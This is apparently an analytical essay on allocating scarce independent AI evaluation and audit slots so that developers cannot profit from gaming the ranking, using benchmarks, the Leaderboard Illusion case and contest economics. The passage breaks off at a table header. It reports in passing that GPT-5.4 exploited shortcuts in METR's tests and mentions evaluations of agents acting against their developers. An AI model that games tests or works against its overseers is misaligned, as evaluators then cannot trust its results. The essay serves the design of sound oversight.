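# Allocating scarce AI evaluation and audit slots so that gaming the ranking does not pay

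## Evaluation slots and why ranking developers for them invites gaming

Independent evaluation of AI means people outside an AI company test its models or examine how the company manages the risks from those models. The testers may work for a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a nonprofit such as METR, or a private firm. They look for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as hacking, and for signs that a model works against its developer's intentions. An audit goes further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the word to mean outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with a judgement of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information.

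Nobody has the capacity to examine every model in this way. An evaluation slot is one place in an independent evaluator's or auditor's schedule, and the allocator is the body that decides which developers get the slots. If the allocator ranks developers by some number and works down the list, a developer just below the cutoff has a reason to improve its number, whether or not its models become safer. The strength of that incentive depends on how much a slot is worth, how much the number matters, and how easily the developer can change it.

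### What a slot contains

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer gives an evaluator into model access, information and time. Black-box access lets the evaluator send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole system and lets the evaluator train the model further. Information includes training data, the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. Time ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days.

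For example, in a June 2026 slot, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a technical setup guide and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

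Staff and compute make up the rest of a slot, and both affect the evaluation's result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of each. When AISI raised the budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the largest budget AISI tried. METR tested how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a human would need, and its first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

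Slots also vary in the time and work they require. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first years, describes three tiers. The light tier uses automated tests and takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. The standard tier involves one to two weeks of testing, some of it manual, and the elevated tier can take several weeks. AISI described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards.

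### Why there are so few

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, reported in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations could run rigorous and secure assessments in August 2025. More people have entered the field since, but the amount of work has also grown.

In July 2026 testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that some of them had far less time with a model before its release than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single API endpoint (the channel through which outside software queries a model) with other testers. The developer limited how fast anyone could query it, so they soon hit the usage cap and could not run large evaluations in the time they had. Costs had also risen. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a well-known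 cybersecurity benchmark. To build it responsibly, he would have had to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

Axios did not count the testers who complained or give averages for earlier years, so its reporting is better evidence that the squeeze exists than of how large it is. Charnock and colleagues note that some recent evaluations had longer windows and access to chains of thought, but that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. I think the shared endpoint is the most important detail for anyone allocating slots, because it means that a second evaluator can shrink the first one's slot without adding much testing.

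Developers can also support only a limited number of outside evaluations. Employees have to set up secure access and supervise it, and a long evaluation can interfere with a release date, according to Charnock and colleagues. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks because companies let them in voluntarily. If he is right, money alone will not create many slots. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, but it also says that there are no standards for what evaluators should see and no settled system for paying them.

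Meanwhile, the typical slot is getting larger. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company during development. Embedded evaluators instead work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's, which takes a lot of staff time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot at OpenAI to which Apollo is committing a team of six for four months, or two person-years of work on a single developer.

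### Who decides which models get examined

Developers mostly decide how evaluation slots are allocated. Brundage and colleagues describe access by bespoke contract, on terms the public rarely sees, with developers able to influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar arrangement more favorably, saying that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Describing the evaluators' position, Chan told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side."

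Evaluators sometimes take the initiative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside AI companies would act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but any company could decline.

AISI has something closer to a selection policy. Its early work concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and it used training compute as one way to identify them. AISI acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. Its choice also depends on access that others can withdraw. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI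 its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, although AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report that by 12 October developers could once more share models with AISI early.

The American government's own criteria are harder to find out. It finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a start date. The text was still unpublished in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

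No public scheme found so far ranks developers by score and hands out evaluation slots in that order, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because so much of the selection happens in private. Parts of such a scheme already exist. AISI uses training compute as a rough numerical screen, and under its tiers a surprising result on a cheap automated test triggers a more expensive one. Cheap tests can also cover many models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new 600-question chemistry benchmark on which Scale AI has already evaluated roughly 30 frontier models. An allocator with three slots and thirty sets of benchmark results would find it natural to rank them by score.

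### Where the demand for audits comes from

Much of the new demand comes from promises that companies made in September 2026. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee-like access." Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

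Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. METR is in the top tier of three. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier, where evaluators do narrower work and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

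OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics thought the pilots fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messaging. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but noted that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

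Law is the other source of demand. Companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice, and they propose three levels of access. US state legislators have also taken up audits, in Illinois through SB 315 and in California through a registry of auditors. A legal duty to undergo an audit would cover developers that have made no pledge, and they would need the same small group of auditors.

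### Slots that developers want and audits that they do not

A developer might game the ranking to get a slot or to avoid one, depending on what it expects from the evaluation. It might want a slot because a certificate could reassure customers, or because a favourable report from a respected evaluator could help its reputation. If governments or large buyers refused to purchase unaudited models, developers would need a slot to sell to them.

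The main benefit of an evaluation slot at present is probably reputational. AISI wrote that the science was too young for its evaluations to serve as certification. Market access is largely a proposal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments build auditing requirements into procurement. If governments did so, a slot and a high place in the ranking could both become worth far more to a developer.

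Other audits are unwelcome because they may uncover a broken commitment or force a company to reveal information it wants to keep private. NDTV reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A developer facing such an audit wants a lower chance of selection, which reverses its incentives. The analysis below concerns slots that developers want even after accounting for the cost and inconvenience of hosting the evaluator.

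### When gaming pays

The score is the number the allocator sees and uses to rank developers. The true score is the score a developer would have if it did nothing to inflate or deflate it. Gaming means spending effort to change the score without changing the safety it is meant to measure, for example by training a model on the questions in a benchmark. A developer that scores higher because it repaired a faulty safeguard has not gamed the score. The gaming cost is what a developer must spend to move from its true score to a different one. The allocation rule is the function that turns scores into each developer's chance of a slot.

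Write *t* for a developer's true score, *s* for the score it could reach by gaming, *p* for its chance of a slot at a given score, *V* for the value of the slot and *c* for the gaming cost. Holding the other developers' scores fixed, the developer games when

*V* × [*p*(*s*) − *p*(*t*)] > *c*(*t*, *s*).

In words, gaming pays only if the value of the slot times the gain in the chance of getting it exceeds the cost of the move. This assumes that the developer cares only about its average gain in money, knows the rule, and can reach the score it pays for. Real developers will be less certain about the rule and the score they can reach. A developer unsure whether its efforts will work should discount the gain, which makes gaming less attractive.

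Here is an example to make the condition concrete. All of its figures are invented. Ten developers, A to J, compete for three slots of equal size, and have the following true scores:

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 90 | 84 | 80 | 76 | 74 | 72 | 68 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Each slot is worth $10 million to whichever developer gets it, and gaming costs $0.2 million a point.

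Suppose first that the allocator uses a strict cutoff, which gives the slots to the top-ranked developers with certainty. If everyone is honest, A, B and C get them. D needs only five more points to reach 81 and overtake C. Those points cost $1 million and raise D's chance of a slot worth $10 million from zero to one. D gains $9 million, C loses its place, and nobody's models are any safer. Even J, at the bottom of the table, could gain $1.8 million by spending $8.2 million on 41 points, if the other scores stayed the same.

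If the allocator instead ignores scores and picks three developers at random, every developer has a 30% chance whatever it does, so the left side of the condition is zero and gaming is a waste of money. But the allocator also loses any information in the scores about where a slot would do the most good.

Between these extremes, a developer's incentive to buy points depends on the slope of the rule, which is how much each extra point of score raises the chance of a slot. A point costs $0.2 million and a slot is worth $10 million, so buying a point is worthwhile only if it raises the developer's chance by more than 0.2/10, or two percentage points. D's five-point move costs $1 million. If it raised D's chance from 30% to 38%, the gain would be worth $0.8 million and D would do better to save its money. If it raised the chance to 45%, the gain would be worth $1.5 million and D would go ahead.

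The two-point threshold depends only on the ratio of the gaming cost to the value of a slot. If a procurement rule raised the value of a slot to $40 million while the cost of gaming stayed the same, the threshold would drop to half a percentage point, and an allocation rule that had given developers no reason to game might start to reward gaming.

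## Choosing what to rank developers on

The example so far has assumed that gaming costs $0.2 million a point, but the actual cost depends on what the allocator measures. A developer can rewrite a policy document in an afternoon, but it cannot easily double the number of users its model has. The allocator also has to decide what a high score should mean, because the developers most worth examining could be the safest, the most dangerous or the least understood.

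### Five grounds for priority

The most obvious way to rank developers is by a safety score, such as the share of harmful requests that their models refuse. Giving slots to the highest scorers makes sense if a slot is a reward or leads to a certificate, but evaluators would probably find the fewest problems in those developers' models. The score is also easy to raise when the test prompts are public, because a developer can train its model to refuse them. Giving slots to the lowest scorers would direct evaluators to apparent problems, but a developer that wanted a slot could then fail the test on purpose.

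Ranking developers on expected risk, which is the probability of serious harm multiplied by its severity, gives priority to capable models with weak safeguards. A developer cannot easily fake a dangerous capability, but it can hide one or understate its safeguards. Training compute, which AISI has used as a rough screen, is expensive to inflate because it requires chips and electricity, but it is only loosely related to risk.

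The allocator could instead rank developers by scale of deployment, since a flaw in a widely used model can hurt more people. This favours the largest companies and overlooks models that a developer uses only internally. A developer can also cheaply inflate its user count with free trials and dormant accounts. Paid usage is harder to fake because it leaves billing records.

Readiness means that a developer can host an evaluator without wasting the first week on setup. Ranking on readiness favours companies with money and compliance staff, which may not be the ones that most need outside scrutiny. Documents describing secure access are easy to write, but working access takes more effort to provide, and the allocator can check it by logging in.

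The last basis for ranking is how much the allocator would learn from an evaluation. Suppose it puts the chance of a serious flaw at 2% for one model, 50% for another and 98% for a third. If the possible harms are equal, the third model has the highest expected risk, but customers and regulators would treat it as dangerous with or without an evaluation. A result for the 50% model is the most likely to change what anyone does. Ranking by expected learning seems best for an allocator whose purpose is to learn about risks, but a developer can make its model look more uncertain by publishing less about it. The allocator would have to require the same basic disclosures from every applicant before judging how much remained unknown.

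### How developers inflate a metric

Selective reporting is the simplest way to game a ranking. A developer can run twelve safety tests and publish only the five with the best results, or test many variants of a model and submit only the highest scorer.

Other methods change the model. A developer can train on the test questions or on similar ones. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a suspected version of this on SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, in which developers choose training examples that closely resemble the test tasks, with effects similar to memorisation. A developer can also tune a model to the metric without using any test questions. If the score rewards refusals, a model that refuses every question containing the word "virus" will score well but be useless to a doctor. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives examples from other software, including clinical algorithms that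 optimise predictions of cost instead of patients' outcomes.

A developer can adopt policies that it does not put into practice. If the allocator gives points for having an incident response plan, the developer can write one that its employees never read.

### The arithmetic of picking the best variant

Suppose a developer has *N* equally good variants of a model, and their measured scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution (the bell curve). The highest score falls below some value *x* only if all *N* scores do. Measuring in standard deviations from the mean, this happens with probability Φ(*x*)ᴺ, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single score falls below *x*. The expected highest score is therefore

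*E*(*N*) = *N* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*,

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of *x*. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula, of which this is the top-ranked case. For ten variants the answer is about 1.54, so the best of ten will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, although no variant is better than any other.

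In the running example, suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points and each extra variant costs $50,000 to prepare and submit.

| Variants tested | Expected gain (standard deviations) | Expected gain (points) | Cost of extra variants | Cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | $0.05 million | $0.03 million |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 | $0.20 million | $0.06 million |
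| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 | $0.45 million | $0.10 million |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 | $0.95 million | $0.17 million |

Developer D needed five points to overtake C. Thirteen variants would add that many on average for $0.6 million, compared with $1 million at the flat rate. The first few variants add the most points per dollar. Going from one variant to two adds 1.7 points for $50,000, while going from ten to twenty adds one point for $500,000.

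If the allocator tests the chosen variant again, the developer loses the part of the gain that came from luck but keeps any part that came from real differences in quality between the variants. With normal distributions, the share of the gain it keeps equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from those differences. If that share is half, a developer that gained 4.6 points by choosing from ten variants would keep 2.3.

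### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of this practice is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, converts the votes into scores on the assumption that the recorded contests are an unbiased sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

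*The Leaderboard Illusion* also used a random sample of contests from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models. It traced 27 private variants to Meta, leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Reka, a smaller company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. According to the paper's conference abstract, one developer tested 27 variants before publishing a model that took second place.

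Singh and colleagues then tried it themselves. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but a developer exploits that noise when it can publish the better of two scores.

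The size of the advantage is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported gains of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from twenty. By the formula above, these imply standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, so they cannot both come from the same simulation. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

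The identical copies allow a rough check. Their margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation from noise was about 10 points, and the best of ten variants would gain about 15 points from noise alone, which is much closer to LMArena's figure. A larger gain would have to come from real differences between variants, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. The fading should reassure an allocator less, though, because a leaderboard can be corrected over the following months, but an evaluator can't recover four weeks spent with the wrong developer.

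The two sides also disagree about access and remedies. LMArena says that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any developer test as many variants as capacity allows. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Singh and colleagues want a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. The ban seems to matter more. The best of three variants gains 0.85 standard deviations, more than half of what the best of ten gains, so a developer that can hide its lower scores keeps most of the benefit even under a strict limit.

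In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. The experiment is still good evidence that a developer can more than double its score on a fixed test without a matching improvement elsewhere.

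### What is known about safety benchmarks

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, and nobody appears to have published a similar investigation of a safety leaderboard. Research from 2026 mostly addresses a different problem, which is that safety benchmarks are only loosely connected to safety. A loose connection makes it easier for developers to game a ranking by raising their scores without improving safety.

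*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. Its recommendations include mapping what a benchmark cannot measure and using better probabilistic metrics. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) cites earlier findings that safety benchmarks concentrate on known risks and reduce complicated situations to a pass or a fail. It also reports interviews with five people who build such benchmarks. The interviewees saw a gap between the benchmarks' purpose and their usefulness for evaluating deployed systems, had trouble getting human raters to agree, and were unsure how to make results hold outside the test. Five interviews cannot show how common these views are, but people who build benchmarks are unlikely to be biased against them.

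*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test but that people read as evidence of broader safety. A good score on single questions may be weak evidence of safety in long conversations, or when the model can use other software. This can happen without anyone cheating, but a developer that knows the allocator counts only single questions has an incentive to spend its money on improving that score.

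Checking a model's overall performance may not expose gaming. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examined models that make predictions about individuals, using four standard datasets. With one exception, the researchers could reverse the decision about any person in the validation data while barely changing the model's measured performance. In two of the datasets, they could push the predicted probability to 0.1 or 0.9 for 99.9% of people. These models are much simpler than language models, but if the same is possible in larger systems, a developer could choose a version that passes the few cases an allocator is known to check, and its average performance would look normal.

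### Why a good predictor may deserve less weight

Even an honest score can do damage if it carries too much weight. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone who has several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Their example is paying teachers by their students' test results, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing. They showed that the reward for one task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it for the person's attention are harder to measure, and that in some cases a fixed wage is best.

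AI developers face the same choice when they assign work to their safety staff. An allocator can easily count refusals, but will struggle to measure how well a company protects its models from theft or whether employees feel able to report problems. Developers will assign staff to work on refusals if that count decides who gets a slot.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can use restrictions in place of rewards when performance is hard to measure. Similarly, *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes requiring an AI system to pass a separate gate on each dimension, so that high accuracy cannot make up for poor human control. It would also reject any claim that lacks verifiable records. That makes it harder to pass with written policies alone, because a company would need logs of real incident drills as well as a plan.

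Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a different reason to reduce a measure's weight. In their model, each agent has a true value η and a gaming ability γ. A decision-maker gives each agent an allocation that rises by β for every point of observed score, so β is the weight on the score. Agents respond by raising their scores to

*x* = η + *m*βγ,

where *m* is how easy the measure is to manipulate. The more weight the score carries, the more gaming it attracts.

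Gaming by itself does not ruin the information. If all ten developers in the running example added five points, the ranking would stay the same. The damage comes from differences in gaming ability, because the decision-maker cannot tell a good developer from a good gamer. When gaming ability is unrelated to true value, and the decision-maker corrects for the average amount of gaming, the mean squared error as a share of the variance in true values is

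(1 − β)² + *k*²β⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real information, and the second is the loss from gaming. The number *k* is *m* times the standard deviation of gaming ability, divided by the standard deviation of true values.

Frankel and Kartik work through the case *k* = 1. A weight of 1 would be perfect if nobody gamed, but here it gives an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the score. If the decision-maker kept re-estimating the weight as agents adapted, the weight would eventually settle at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, with an error of 0.29. The formula gives a best weight of 0.91 for a measure that is harder to game (*k* = 0.25) and 0.42 for one that is easier to game (*k* = 2).

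Most of the benefit in this example comes from accounting for gaming at all. Moving from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts the error by only about 9%, and the allocator has to stick to the lower weight. Once developers have adapted to 0.59, the new data will look reliable enough to justify 0.74. If the allocator then raises the weight, developers will expect it to do so again and will resume gaming. The model also assumes a smooth rule without competition for a fixed number of slots, so an allocator should rely on the direction of the result but not the exact weights.

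### Withheld questions and secret weights

An allocator can also make gaming harder by hiding part of the test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, distinguish between openness about the questions and openness about the procedure. In their model, a question's power to tell models apart is

φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*).

Here θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best models, and *z* measures, from 0 to 1, how much developers have seen the question or tuned their models to it. The function φ (not the bell curve used earlier) peaks when θ matches *c*. A fully exposed question (*z* = 1) is worthless, whatever its difficulty.

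They conclude that evaluators should hide the questions in current use but publish who governs the test, how they write questions and check for leaks, and when they retire old material. Much of this follows directly from their model's assumptions that exposure harms a test and open procedures improve it. The recommendation is still sensible. A private benchmark with private procedures may resist memorisation, but developers can lobby the people who run it, and have more reason to when more depends on the score.

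Hiding the weights is more controversial. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, describe how American law schools responded to a magazine's published ranking formula. Some cut their full-time intake to raise median admissions scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve employment figures. The paper's model has a worker with two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer commits to choosing at random between two pay schemes, each favouring one task, so a worker who dislikes risk puts effort into both as insurance.

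Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent scheme does better than this method if the worker has no private information about the tasks, if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. A large company may care very little about the risk attached to one slot.

The running example shows how this weakens the method. Suppose there are two measures, the allocator will use only one, and D can overtake C by gaining five points on that measure, which costs $1 million. If D knows which measure counts, it gains $9 million, as before. If the allocator chooses by flipping a coin after the deadline, D can spend $2 million to cover both measures and still gain $8 million. With *n* equally likely measures, covering each one costs $1 million and brings in $10 million divided by *n* on average, so D stops covering them only when there are more than ten.

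The main objection to secrecy is that it reduces accountability. A rejected developer cannot check whether the allocator followed its own rule, and an allocator that wants to favour someone can do so unnoticed. Secrets also leak, probably to the companies with the best connections. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested the effect of openness in an experiment that paid people in Kenya if an app's algorithm classified them as, for example, high earners. Telling people how the algorithm worked reduced the predictive performance of standard methods by 23% on average. The reduction was about 8% for a method that took into account how difficult manipulation was when setting its weights.

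This suggests that an allocator with well-chosen weights can safely disclose most of its rule. It could publish the possible measures and the odds of using each, draw the weights after developers submit their results, and then publish the weights and every score. Developers would not know the weights when deciding whether to game the ranking, but could check the decision afterwards. The scheme that Ederer and colleagues studied works much the same way, since the employer commits to the odds in advance.

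### Estimating what gaming costs

Choosing the measures depends on knowing how much it costs to move each one, and developers have no reason to report that honestly. The allocator can find out by paying other people to game the measures.

It should begin by listing the cheapest ways to raise each measure without improving safety. It can then hire independent teams, give each an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), and pay them to raise the score using those methods. Before and after, the allocator runs the public test and a fresh, unpublished test of the same property. Any rise on the fresh test counts as real improvement, so

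gaming cost per point = money spent ÷ (rise on public test − rise on fresh test).

If a team spends $300,000 and gains eight points on the public test but two on the fresh one, six of the eight points came from gaming, at a cost of $50,000 each.

A single figure for how hard a score is to raise may mislead, because later points are usually harder to gain. Björkegren and colleagues dealt with this by offering 1,557 people randomly assigned payments to change how they used their phones, then comparing responses to different offers to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones. Average call length was easier to change than the variation in length, which suggests that allocators should look for measures that a developer cannot move with one simple action.

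An allocator could likewise vary what it pays its teams per gamed point. Suppose that teams offered $50,000 a point stop after two points and teams offered $100,000 stop after four. The cost of the next point then rises by $25,000 with each point gained, and five points would cost about $312,500 in total. Hired teams may be less skilled than a leading developer's own staff, so the allocator should treat their costs as an upper estimate.

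The allocator should also estimate costs separately for large and small developers. A large company may already have dozens of spare variants, its own computing power and employees who know the benchmark well, while a small one has to pay for all of these. The allocator can simulate this difference by giving some teams ready-made variants and cheap computing while others pay market prices.

Suppose this shows that gaming the benchmark costs a large developer $50,000 per point and a small one $200,000. If the benchmark were the whole score and each point raised the chance of a $10 million slot by one percentage point, a point would be worth $100,000, so only the large developer would profit from gaming. The average cost, $125,000, is more than a point is worth, so an allocator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the rule was safe. The allocator should therefore plan around the lowest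 cost that any likely applicant faces.

The last step is to turn these costs into weights. If the total score is a weighted sum of several measures on the same 100-point scale, raising it by one point through a measure with weight *w* and gaming cost *c* per point costs *c*/*w*. A developer will game the measure with the lowest *c*/*w*, so that figure is the gaming cost of the total score.

Suppose the benchmark costs $50,000 a point to game and an outside inspection of safeguards costs $400,000 a point. With equal weights, a developer can raise its total by one point for $100,000 by gaming only the benchmark. Cutting the benchmark's weight to a quarter raises that cost to $200,000, the figure in the running example. Cutting it to a ninth would raise the cost to $450,000, but the allocator would lose most of the information the benchmark provides. These cost estimates go out of date as developers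 learn the tests, so the allocator should redo them before each round.

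## What strict cutoffs and queues do to incentives

Measures that are hard to fake raise the cost of gaming, but whether this deters anyone also depends on the allocation rule. In the running example, a point is worth buying if it raises a developer's chance of a slot by more than two percentage points. Under a strict cutoff, one point can raise that chance from 0 to 100 percent.

### One point for a whole slot

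C holds the last slot with a score of 80, and D, at 76, needs five more points to take it. Gaining three points gets D nothing, because 79 is still below 80, but gaining two more gets D the whole slot.

A $10 million slot justifies buying up to 50 points. If the other developers stay honest, every developer outside the top three is close enough to profit:

| Developer | Points needed to reach 81 | Cost at $0.2 million a point | Gain after paying | Cost if each point is harder than the last |
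|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | $1.0 million | $9.0 million | $0.3 million |
| E | 7 | $1.4 million | $8.6 million | $0.6 million |
| F | 9 | $1.8 million | $8.2 million | $1.0 million |
| G | 13 | $2.6 million | $7.4 million | $2.1 million |
| H | 21 | $4.2 million | $5.8 million | $5.5 million |
| I | 31 | $6.2 million | $3.8 million | $12.0 million |
| J | 41 | $8.2 million | $1.8 million | $21.0 million |

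The last column uses the cost curve from the hypothetical hired teams, for whom each point cost $25,000 more than the one before. On that curve, developers I and J would lose money by gaming, but D would pay less than a third of what it pays at the flat rate. Rising costs therefore deter developers far below a cutoff from gaming it, but not those just below it.

A rule is gaming-proof if the earlier condition for profitable gaming fails for every possible move. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, state this as a limit on how fast the chance of a slot can rise. In the notation used here, it is that

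*p*(*s*) − *p*(*t*) ≤ *c*(*t*, *s*) / *V*

for every true score *t* and every other score *s* that a developer could reach. In the running example, the chance of a slot needs at least 50 points of score to climb from zero to certainty. A strict cutoff breaks the condition whenever a small change in the score is cheap. Their model has a very large number of applicants and a fixed rule, whereas in a ranking the score a developer needs also depends on what its rivals do.

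Random error in the scores slightly weakens the incentive to game them. Suppose each score has an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and consider only C and D. Without gaming, D would finish ahead of C 17% of the time. Buying five extra points for $1 million would raise that to 59%, a gain worth $4.2 million. The standard deviation would have to reach about 14 points before every extra point cost more than it was worth. With that much error, D would beat C 42% of the time without gaming, so the ranking would be a poor guide to which of them had the higher true score.

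### When everyone buys points

C can see D's opportunity too. If D moves to 81, C can retake the slot by buying two points for $0.4 million, and D can respond in the same way, which turns the ranking into a spending contest. Developers cannot recover money already spent, so at each step they compare the price of two more points with the value of a whole slot.

Economists call a contest an all-pay contest if the highest spender wins and the losers don't get their money back. Take one slot worth *V* and *n* equal contestants. None of them can settle on a predictable amount, because a rival could spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing plans, each contestant chooses an amount at random between zero and *V*. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that a given rival spends less than *x*, then

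*V* × *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ − *x* = 0.

The left side is the average gain from spending *x*. It has to be the same for every amount a contestant might choose, and it is zero because a contestant that spends nothing wins nothing. Solving for *F* gives average spending of *V*/*n* per contestant, so together the contestants spend an average of *V*, the full value of the slot.

The Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, is less harsh. A contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so the biggest spender can still lose. If one contestant spends *x* and each of the others spends *y*, its average gain is

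*V* × *x* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*) − *x*.

It keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly a dollar to the expected prize, which happens when *V*(*n* − 1)*y* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*)² = 1. Since the contestants are equal, *x* and *y* are the same in equilibrium, and each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Total spending is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For a slot worth $10 million:

| Contestants | Tullock, each | Tullock, total | All-pay, each on average | All-pay, total on average |
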